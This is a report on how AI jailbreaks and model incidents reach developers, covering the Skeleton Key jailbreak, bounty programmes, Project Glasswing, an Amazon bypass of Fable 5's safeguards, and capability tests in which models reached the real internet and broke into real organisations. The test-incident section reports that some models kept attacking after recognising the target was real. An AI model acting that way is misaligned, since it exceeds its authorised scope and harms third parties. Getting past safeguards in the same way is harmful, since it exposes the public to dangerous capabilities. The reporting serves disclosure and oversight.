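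Jones also told O'Brien that the "core issue" was in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems he saw in Copilot Designer. If so, Microsoft could have fixed much of its product without waiting for OpenAI to change DALL-E 3. Soon after Jones's March letters, Copilot Designer appeared to be filtering its output heavily, according to a news report that the Genetic Literacy Project republished. Sending Jones to OpenAI in December therefore addressed only part of the problem, because Microsoft also needed to fix its own safeguards.

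### Skeleton Key

Microsoft tested Skeleton Key in April and May 2024. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* lists seven models on which it worked:

- Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct
- Google's Gemini Pro
- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o
- Mistral's Mistral Large
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus
- Cohere's Command R Plus

Microsoft asked each model for forbidden material on subjects including explosives, biological weapons, self-harm, racism and drugs. It reported that all seven "complied fully and without censorship". GPT-4 resisted, except when the attacker used a form of access that most ordinary products do not give users. Skeleton Key was a universal jailbreak by any definition in use, but Microsoft did not say how many attempts it made, how often they succeeded, or whether the answers were accurate enough to help someone build a weapon.

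Microsoft told the affected developers about the technique before publishing it, but did not say when it told them. ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* dates the publication to June 26. Testing began in April at the earliest, so the developers had less than three months to prepare, and perhaps only a few weeks. Before the June post, Microsoft had also briefly discussed the technique in a talk at its Build conference, under the name "Master Key".

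By the time of the post, Microsoft had protected its own services. It used Prompt Shields, a filter that looks for attempts to manipulate a model, to block the attack on models it managed in its Azure cloud. It also updated the software behind its Copilot assistants and added the attack to PyRIT, a toolkit customers can use to test their own systems.

Azure's filters did not protect companies that used Claude 3 Opus directly from Anthropic or ran Llama 3 on their own machines. In its post, Microsoft explained how the attack worked and how Azure blocked it. It also said it had helped the developers work out how to respond, but it did not report what any of them changed, so readers could not tell from the post whether the attack still worked elsewhere.

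### The two cases side by side

| | Jones and DALL-E 3 | Skeleton Key |
|---|---|---|
| Who was told first | Jones's managers at Microsoft, on December 1, 2023. Jones wrote to OpenAI on December 9. | The affected developers, at some point before June 26, 2024. |
| Who could act | OpenAI could change the model and its own products. Microsoft could filter or withdraw its image tools. | Each developer could change its model. Microsoft could filter requests on Azure and in Copilot. |
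| Who judged the finding | Microsoft and OpenAI each assessed it and rejected it. | Microsoft assessed its own finding. It gave no severity rating. |
| What became public | The claim and the denials, but not the method or any test results. | The method, the models and Microsoft's filters, but not success rates or the developers' fixes. |

Jones could only send reports, and the two companies whose products he criticised decided whether he was right. With Skeleton Key in 2024, by contrast, Microsoft could test several firms' models, contact their developers, protect its own customers and choose when to publish. It didn't need anyone outside the company to agree that the finding was serious before it acted.

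The companies' interests also differed between the two cases. Jones wanted Microsoft to stop selling a product, while Microsoft used its Skeleton Key post to recommend Azure's filters to customers. The evidence differed as well, so the different outcomes shouldn't be attributed to interests alone. Microsoft reported that its technique worked on seven models, whereas both companies said that Jones's had failed. Almost everything known about Skeleton Key comes from Microsoft, and the developers it notified might have described that notice less favourably.

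### How Microsoft takes reports now

In late 2024, Microsoft's bounty terms still treated offensive answers from Copilot as out of scope and directed people to a separate link. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, now lets researchers report such content through the same portal as security flaws by selecting "AI derived harm". These reports still typically earn no bounty.

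The staff who receive these reports now have a written Microsoft classification to apply, which covers eleven kinds of harmful content, including weapons information, sexual content and help with malicious acts. Reviewers consider how detailed the answer is and whether the same information is easy to find elsewhere, then decide only whether the report is in scope. Microsoft rates the severity of security flaws but not of content problems, so it has no published scale that would rank a universal jailbreak above a single rude image.

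According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 13% of cases as AI-derived harm and 28% as "not a vulnerability", though it warns that the data are noisy. It also wrote response playbooks on 13 topics for its security, product and legal teams. Little of this work is public. As of November 2025, Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* page, which credits people for AI safety reports, had one entry.

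Microsoft also has a new internal rule for finished AI applications that it obtains from other firms. Its teams must have a plan for incidents, coordinate with the original developer where feasible, and pass on problems "where appropriate". These requirements would have been useful to Jones in principle, but Copilot Designer was Microsoft's own product with OpenAI's model inside, so it would probably have fallen under a different part of the standard.

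### How OpenAI takes reports now

OpenAI has added programmes for certain kinds of findings but still keeps most jailbreaks out of its security process. In July 2024, its bounty programme did not accept reports about a model's behaviour and sent people to a feedback form instead. The programme promised legal protection to researchers who followed its rules. As of June 2026, OpenAI's policy on cataloguing security flaws still excluded jailbreaks and referred finders to "dedicated channels".

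In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for dangerous behaviour that may not be a conventional security flaw. It accepts reports of attacks such as those in which a stranger's text takes over a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. SecurityWeek reported rewards of up to $7,500. Jailbreaks remain excluded, although OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy.

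OpenAI runs private programmes for the jailbreaks it considers most dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for universal biology jailbreaks permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Invited testers can get much closer attention than Jones did. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI staff met the UK AI Security Institute about once a week and worked through more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the institute.

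A Microsoft engineer with a finding like Jones's would still have to split the report between the two companies. Microsoft would accept the harmful images through its portal as a problem with Copilot, but under its bounty terms, flaws in OpenAI's model should be reported to OpenAI. OpenAI would probably reject the report from its public safety bounty as a jailbreak, and its biology programme would not cover it. Someone who found a jailbreak like Skeleton Key might qualify for the $50,000 if it worked on questions about biological weapons. But depending on the non-disclosure agreement, that person might need OpenAI's permission to warn the other developers.

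## Through which private channels do partners report to developers?

A partner can report a vulnerability through a trusted-partner programme, an agreement between AI companies, a bounty programme or a testing contract. Any of these can get a finding to the developer quickly, but their published terms seldom specify whether other developers, customers or the public will be told. In July 2026, a testing firm called Irregular and its clients dealt with a serious failure privately within days. The four developers involved then took seven weeks to acknowledge it publicly, one after another.

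### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving chosen organisations access to its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public. Anthropic wanted companies to be able to repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic named 12 launch partners, including itself. Of the other 11, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft also host Claude on their clouds. The rest were the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

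On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, each of which first had to meet its security requirements (9to5Mac, 2026). Samsung and NATO were reportedly among them. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, which brings the total close to the announced 150. At the government's request, Anthropic also cut off a telecommunications company that already had access.

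Partners receive the model and a share of up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected them to search their own systems for flaws and run penetration tests (authorised practice attacks), among other tasks, according to a statement quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’*. In return, partners share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able", according to ai-era.pages.dev's *Project Glasswing*, an unofficial summary. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

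Nearly all of this concerns flaws that partners find in other software by using the model. If JPMorganChase used Mythos to find a hole in an open-source program, the program's maintainers would have to fix it, and Anthropic might play no part in the repair. Anthropic says that partners work with third parties to sort through the model's findings. As in ordinary coordinated disclosure, Anthropic withholds the details until patches are widely deployed.

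A partner that found a flaw in Mythos itself would have to report it to Anthropic. For example, a partner might notice during a penetration test that the model was attacking a machine it had been told to leave alone. The other partners would want to know about this before running similar tests. Getting Mythos to help with work that Fable 5's classifiers would block is not a bypass for the many Glasswing partners that have permission to do that work.

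Anthropic does not appear to have published any requirement that Glasswing partners report such a flaw, any deadline for reporting it, or any rule about who else should be told. The partners' private contracts may cover these points. Partners do discuss jailbreaks with Anthropic, and they are working together on a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Amazon also promptly told Anthropic about its own researchers' bypass of Fable 5 in June, according to Herrera and Nolan. However, Fable 5 was on general release, so Amazon could have found and reported the bypass without being a Glasswing partner.

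### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Glasswing connects partners to one developer, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets developers warn each other. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced AI models. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

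The agreement matters most when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are cloud hosts as well as members, so if one of them found such a jailbreak, it would have an established way to tell rival developers. Without the agreement, the host's staff might need to consult lawyers before telling one supplier about another's weakness.

A bank or a hired tester is not a member of the Forum, so it would need a member to pass on its report. Some developers are also outside the Forum. Microsoft's Skeleton Key jailbreak of 2024 worked on models from six developers, and a warning sent only through the Forum would not have reached two of them, Mistral and Cohere, which were not members when the agreement was announced. The announcement also included no public deadline for sharing findings and no promise to customers, who may learn of a problem only if one of the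 six companies decides to tell them.

### Bounty programmes, public and private

Finders who have no other relationship with the developer can use bounty programmes, and a partner's employees might too. In an invitation-only programme, the developer chooses the finders and can require secrecy before they start, as OpenAI does with the non-disclosure agreement for its biology bounty. In a public programme, the developer publishes its rules and accepts reports from strangers.

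After restoring Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne's reporting platform where security researchers can submit potential cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model for Anthropic to review. Techniques that only make Claude reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) do not count, because Anthropic publishes those instructions. The programme's description does not cover jailbreaks on other subjects, such as biological weapons.

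When Anthropic announced the programme, it did not mention a reward or a deadline for its replies. It also did not say whether finders must keep their reports confidential, when they may publish, or whether Anthropic will pass findings on to other developers or to cloud hosts. A cloud host deciding whether to use the programme, for example, would want to know whether it could still warn its customers after submitting a report.

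Anthropic's draft severity scale gives finders a reason to keep quiet. One of its four scores measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that "is kept confidential by a trusted reporter" gets zero. This makes some sense, because secrecy reduces the immediate danger. But a technique that is "so easy to find that it might as well be public" also gets the full score, and Anthropic does not explain which rule applies when a trusted partner keeps an easily found jailbreak secret. If the lower score applied, the rating could understate the danger, because an attacker could still find the same technique independently.

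### Hired testers and the Irregular case

Hired testers often know more about a model than other partners do, because developers give them access before release and may switch off the model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them. They normally report to the client that commissioned the work. A tester with several clients may be the first to see that the same problem affects competing developers.

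Irregular tests models for several leading developers. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company says it runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information.

In some tests in the spring of 2026, models could reach the real internet although their developers had told them they could not. A few then broke into the systems of real organisations, apparently treating them as part of the exercise. These incidents raised the same questions about whom to tell as a jailbreak does, although nobody was trying to get past the models' safeguards. They involved a tester with four affected clients.

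Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told the four developers in late July. But according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first warning went from Anthropic to Irregular. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on July 23. It had identified three incidents by the next day and notified Irregular on July 27. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later (OpenAI, 2026).

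Neither company had noticed the problem when it happened, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found the breaches in six of the runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Irregular says ordinary monitoring tools help little, because they flag most of the attacks that a model is supposed to make during such a test. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have checked the internet connections before testing began and reviewed the records more thoroughly.

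Anthropic and OpenAI published separate accounts, while Meta and Google confirmed stories journalists had already obtained. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited people familiar with the Meta incident. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google gave its confirmation after a story in *The Wall Street Journal*.

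| Developer | Date in 2026 | What prompted the disclosure | The developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 | Its own review | Three models gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access. |
| OpenAI | August 4 | Irregular's notice of July 29 | A model attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured test environment. |
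| Meta | August 5 | A report in The Information | A model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. |
| Google | September 18 | A report in *The Wall Street Journal* | Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped each time. Google said the companies knew and that Irregular had changed its procedures. |

The date for Meta comes from a letter that US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) sent the company on August 7. Meta's explanation appears in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta also promised to publish more once it had established the facts, according to Ticong's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google had disclosed little by late September. It named neither the companies nor the version of Gemini involved, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked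 three companies during security tests* (2026).

### Was it one issue?

Irregular maintains that the later disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue Anthropic had disclosed on July 30, and that this issue came from "a single evaluation scenario". Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for the scenario without realising that it matched a real web domain. Models from several developers searched for the fictional company, and some found a real company instead.

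OpenAI's account fits this explanation, and so does the most serious of Anthropic's three incidents, which accounted for four of its six runs. But Anthropic reports a different scenario for each incident, and in the other two the models reached real organisations by other routes. Writing about Google, Sabin describes one fictional company that shared its name with a real one, whereas *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026) reports matching names on all three occasions.

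Irregular's claim is therefore reasonable if "issue" means the unintended internet access, which all four developers' incidents involved. If "issue" means a single faulty scenario, Anthropic's evidence contradicts the claim.

The companies also explain the internet access differently. Meta attributed it to an error by Irregular, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A source told Sabin's publication, Axios, that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically used the internet. Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic tests, so the person who set up a test could have left the connection open on purpose while the developer's staff assumed it was closed.

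Constantin argues that the events were a problem of supplier management, because they all came from one badly configured test environment. If four developers had independently lost control of their models, the events would tell us more about what the models can do. This is a useful correction to the impression that four separate announcements gave, but the models' behaviour still matters. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Google reported that Gemini stopped too.

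Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how much this behaviour matters. Irregular does not think the main incident revealed anything notable about any particular model, because the real domain was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken in. Anthropic regards its incidents as mainly operational failures, but it also found that Claude Mythos 5 had gone to unacceptable lengths in one of them. It plans more training to address this. A tester that blamed only the test environment might fix it and never report a flaw in the model.

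### What private reporting settled

The private exchanges stopped the immediate problem. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Irregular disabled the affected test and says it resolved the issue before Anthropic's announcement. An unnamed source cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) said Irregular had since taken all its tests offline and would keep them there until it had a new process for containing the models.

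Irregular also passed the warning to competing developers. It notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and it says all the relevant developers knew by late July. OpenAI says Irregular also told it about related incidents at other developers. All four developers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions the Forum in its account. The warning appears to have passed between developers through Irregular, their common supplier, instead.

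### What it left open

Nobody seems to have been responsible for telling the public how many developers were involved. Irregular waited to publish its account until "all relevant customers" had commented, out of respect for their processes. Its post is undated, but if Irregular published it before September 18, readers could not have known that Google was also affected.

A joint announcement would have made the common cause clear from the start, but it might have delayed the news. Anthropic published three days after notifying Irregular. If all four companies had agreed to wait for the slowest, the public might have heard nothing until September. The usual argument for an embargo was weak here, because Irregular had already fixed the test environment and attackers had little to gain from learning about it. Anthropic still withheld most of its records to avoid exposing the organisations its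 models had entered. In the statement that Kitson and Sabin quote, Google gave no reason for its longer silence.

Irregular could have announced in July that several unnamed clients were affected and that details would follow. FIRST, the association of security response teams, recommends this kind of limited notice for software flaws. Irregular's contracts may have forbidden it, since even an unnamed client might be easy to identify when so few companies build such models.

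Another tester, the UK AI Security Institute, coordinated publication more closely. It discovered on July 28 that models from two developers had gone beyond the limits of one of its tests, but did not tell OpenAI until August 3. The institute and OpenAI both published accounts the next day. OpenAI did not name the other developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

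The organisations whose systems the models entered had the strongest claim to early notice. By July 30, Anthropic had reached only two of the three organisations its models had entered, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Google, OpenAI and Irregular all say the affected parties were notified, but it is less clear who contacted whom. Irregular says models from different developers attacked the same domain. The domain's owner might have needed records from several competing companies to work out everything that had happened, but no public account describes a joint report to that owner.

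Other customers, such as a Glasswing partner running penetration tests with a Mythos model, would also want to know that Mythos 5 had once wrongly concluded that the real internet was a simulation. Partners could learn this from Anthropic's public post on July 30, three days after the affected organisations were due to be told. Anthropic does not mention any separate warning to partners or cloud hosts. It says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour, which is reassuring for most customers but less so for those allowed to use fewer safeguards.

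Governments may not be told either. Blunt Rochester asked Meta whether it had told any federal agency, and when it had notified the affected company. She also called for federal disclosure requirements for tests of advanced models. Private contracts between a developer and a tester can require notice to officials, as can voluntary promises like those Anthropic has made to the US government, but a reporting channel alone does not.

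Both sides plan to settle more of this in advance. OpenAI intends to set clearer rules with its testers for reporting and escalating incidents. Irregular wants to document each test's assumptions with its clients and agree beforehand on how to share evidence, such as records of a model's actions. Agreeing on how to share evidence would be particularly useful when several developers are involved, because the records one company needs to investigate a breach may contain another company's secrets.

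## What happened when Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards?

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of the model's release on June 9, 2026. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the finding. The next evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

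Those involved broadly agree on these dates but disagree about what the government told Anthropic before the order and whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Most of the evidence on both points comes from unnamed people on either side.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work, and made Fable 5 generally available. When Fable 5's classifiers blocked a high-risk question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*.

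Anthropic relied on Fable 5's safeguards to keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities, which the company ranks above those of every other model and all but the best human experts. Anthropic and the administration later disagreed about how much of that ability Amazon's researchers had gained access to.

News reports sometimes use "Mythos" to mean Fable 5, Mythos 5 or the Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received in April, so a report that somebody gained access to Mythos could refer to any of the three.

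Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and nobody had objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic itself said it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). US officials had also helped test the safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

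An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic doesn't dispute that it knew. It had said at launch that some jailbreaks were likely, and it had planned to make them narrow or hard to find and to catch attackers through monitoring.

### What Amazon was to Anthropic

GeekWire reported that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. Fortune (2026) put the figures at about $8 billion invested and up to $25 billion to come. Both pairs add up to $33 billion, so the outlets probably differ only over whether to count $5 billion as already paid. Fortune also attributed more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter to Anthropic.

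Amazon was also a Glasswing launch partner and hosted Fable 5 on its cloud, so its own customers lost access when Anthropic withdrew the model. The Next Web (2026) reported that an Amazon spokesperson pointed to a status update confirming this.

Amazon's staff therefore had several ways to reach Anthropic quickly. Amazon also had its own contacts in government because it sells cloud services to many public-sector customers.

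### From a test to a phone call

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites reports that they used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld. According to Fortune, they needed only to rephrase a question. Anthropic says that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one. GeekWire noted that Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the bugs were in at least four programs.

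On Thursday, June 11, Jassy was on a previously scheduled call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned the finding, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent, according to two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because he feared attackers might use such a model against banks. Jassy spoke to him the same day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers.

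Other reports make the approach sound more deliberate. Axios wrote that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on how its staff had got past the safeguards. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said Bessent was the first official to hear of the problem, which doesn't fit with Jassy raising it on the earlier call. Jassy may have mentioned it in passing and followed up with the written report on Thursday night. But people close to Amazon also had reason to call the disclosure unplanned, because the consequences for Amazon's partner were so severe.

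It is unclear whether officials had asked Amazon to test the model. According to Nolan, Politico quoted an unnamed source familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the government had asked for feedback on it. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote on X that a trusted partner "who was testing Fable came forward". His wording, quoted in the Miami Herald, suggests that Amazon volunteered the finding.

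Amazon's spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and declined to discuss details. The statement could refer to a request in June, but it doesn't confirm one. Officials might also have asked what Amazon thought of the new model without expecting its researchers to attack it.

### The other companies that called

Amazon was apparently not the only company to raise concerns. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, though GeekWire's summary of the story counted Amazon among the five. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story published by Arab News, cites one unnamed source who described Jassy as one of several technology leaders to raise concerns.

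None of these reports names the other companies or says what they told officials. If each had found its own way past the safeguards, the government would have had much better evidence that Fable 5 was easy to misuse. But they may have heard about Amazon's finding and called to repeat it, or called about Mythos in general. In either case, their calls would have added nothing to the technical evidence, and word of an unfixed jailbreak may have spread to half a dozen companies within two or three days of the launch.

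The little evidence there is favours the second explanation. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said it understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. Anthropic could have been wrong, because officials had told it so little, but the later accounts of the negotiations also mention only Amazon's jailbreak.

### Did Amazon tell Anthropic first?

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" before Jassy spoke with officials. They attribute the details of Jassy's calls to two people familiar with Amazon, but they give no source for the notice to Anthropic. Axios, Semafor and GeekWire neither mention the notice nor deny it, and nothing Anthropic has published contradicts the claim.

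Anthropic has not confirmed it either. In its June 12 statement, it referred to potential jailbreaks that "have been disclosed to us", but did not say who disclosed them or when. Its longer account, published on June 30, begins with the government becoming aware of Amazon's report. Anthropic would have had an obvious reason to complain if Amazon, its largest cloud partner, had gone to the government without telling it, and it did not complain publicly. But it also had good reasons not to criticise a company that had invested $13 billion in it.

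A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the June 12 warning that it considered Fable 5 a national security threat. Anthropic may still have known about the bypass, since Amazon could have sent its report to Anthropic's security staff a day earlier.

If Amazon did tell Anthropic first, it did so at most two days before Jassy spoke to Bessent, and possibly only a few hours before, because Fable 5 came out on Tuesday and the two men spoke on Thursday. Under FIRST's guidelines, Anthropic could still have expected Amazon to warn it before briefing officials, but Herrera and Nolan don't mention a warning. Jassy could hardly have warned Anthropic before an unplanned remark, but Amazon could have called Anthropic before he spoke to Bessent.

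### June 12: the demand and the order

On Friday the government told Anthropic to act, and the two sides describe that conversation differently.

| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| When talks began | An unnamed official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. | An unnamed source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time. |
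| What officials wanted | Sacks wrote that they asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. | The same Anthropic source said that they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. |
| What reason they gave | Sacks wrote that the administration told Anthropic about the jailbreak. | The source said that the caller cited a "national security threat" and gave no details. Anthropic's own statement says that officials later described the jailbreak, but only verbally. |
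| How Anthropic answered | Sacks wrote: "Dario refused." An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic at first said "this is not a real issue". | An unnamed source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. |

If the call came at 1 p.m., the deadline passed at about 2:30 with both models still running. Amodei spoke to several senior officials that day. According to Nolan's summary of Politico's reporting, he argued that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision.

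Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Amodei, on President Trump's instructions. He said the problem needed a quick solution and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way, a US official told Axios. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Amodei. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m.

The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Herrera and Nolan. This included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation pointed out in Arab News that even its Canadian and British employees could no longer do research on the models.

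The order technically allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users in real time. When Amodei called Lutnick back that night and said the order would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the official who spoke to Axios. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

The administration says that officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn and that Anthropic did not withdraw it voluntarily. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, also reports that Amodei resisted requests to pull the model. Anthropic's statement of June 12 is consistent with both accounts, since the company argued there that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

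The more serious charge is that Anthropic refused to repair the safeguards. Sacks is the only person to have made it under his own name. The reports that quote him do not say he was on the calls with Amodei, and he had clashed publicly with Anthropic for months. Anthropic's denial comes from one unnamed person, so neither version has strong support.

The 90-minute deadline helps explain how both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, and satisfying the government took until the end of June. Nobody could have done all of that in 90 minutes, so if officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model that afternoon, he may have taken this as a demand to withdraw it. Officials may have concluded that he would do neither if he replied that the finding was not serious.

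Anthropic had intermediate options, such as pausing access to Fable 5 for a few days or making the classifiers refuse nearly all questions about security. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. It is unclear whether anyone proposed a temporary pause to Amodei in those terms. In Sacks's account, reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), Amodei said the jailbreak posed no serious risk, and Anthropic put keeping its consumer model on sale ahead of safety.

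### When did Anthropic have the written report?

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic complained that the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak, but also said it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order. These claims are consistent if someone other than the government gave Anthropic the report. The most likely source is Amazon, whose researchers wrote it, though Anthropic does not say so.

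Anthropic therefore had the report by the time it published the statement, only hours after the order. It probably had the report, or at least a good description of the technique, somewhat earlier. The statement says Anthropic had already found that other public models could discover the same flaws, and that comparison would have taken some time. A source told Axios that after officials warned of the export controls, Anthropic's staff were already arguing to them that the bypass was simple and worked on other models. Anthropic also gave the report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it.

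None of this shows whether Anthropic had the report before 1 p.m. on Friday. If it did, its complaint that the government had explained nothing on that call would matter less, because Anthropic could have guessed what the call was about. If Amazon sent the report only afterwards, Anthropic had to assess a technical claim and decide whether to withdraw its main product in the same afternoon.

Anthropic's first public description of the finding was also incomplete. On June 12 it said that the technique had identified a few minor flaws that were already known. On June 30 it added that Fable 5 had produced a working demonstration of an attack on one of them. Anthropic maintains that every other model it tested could do the same.

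### Why the government moved so quickly

Officials had been considering export controls on Anthropic before Jassy called. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5's launch, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The White House told Axios that a couple of weeks before the order, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls because a foreign company with access to Mythos allegedly had ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

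This was the telecommunications company that Anthropic removed from Glasswing at the government's request. News reports identified it as SK Telecom of South Korea, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic cut off SK Telecom's access without any threat of export controls. Whether or not there was such a threat, the episode left security officials worried about who could use Mythos abroad. Amazon's report then suggested that anyone might be able to get some of the same abilities from the public version.

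The suspicion about China may also have influenced the order more directly. A single unnamed person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. Nolan, summarizing the story, wrote that the group used Amazon's jailbreak, but the version of Albergotti's article updated on June 13 does not include this claim. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company about the jailbreak or the order.

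Anthropic and the government had also been at odds since the winter over military use of its models. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes unless autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance were excluded. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Sacks and a White House official denied that this dispute had anything to do with the June order. The dispute over foreign access better explains why the government chose export controls, since it concerned the same family of models and the government had already threatened to impose such controls. But the Pentagon dispute probably made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurance that the finding was minor.

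### Nineteen days offline

Talks resumed on Saturday, June 13. Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, represented the government. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, and Sarah Heck, its head of policy, represented the company, according to Quartz (2026). By Sunday Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington, and the Commerce Department was due to meet three of them, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, on Monday.

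The Monday talks ended with the controls still in place. Officials continued to believe that users could disable some of Fable 5's guardrails and reach the stronger hacking abilities of Mythos, according to a Wired report quoted by Political Wire (2026). Wired relied on three unnamed sources. Press accounts at the time said officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

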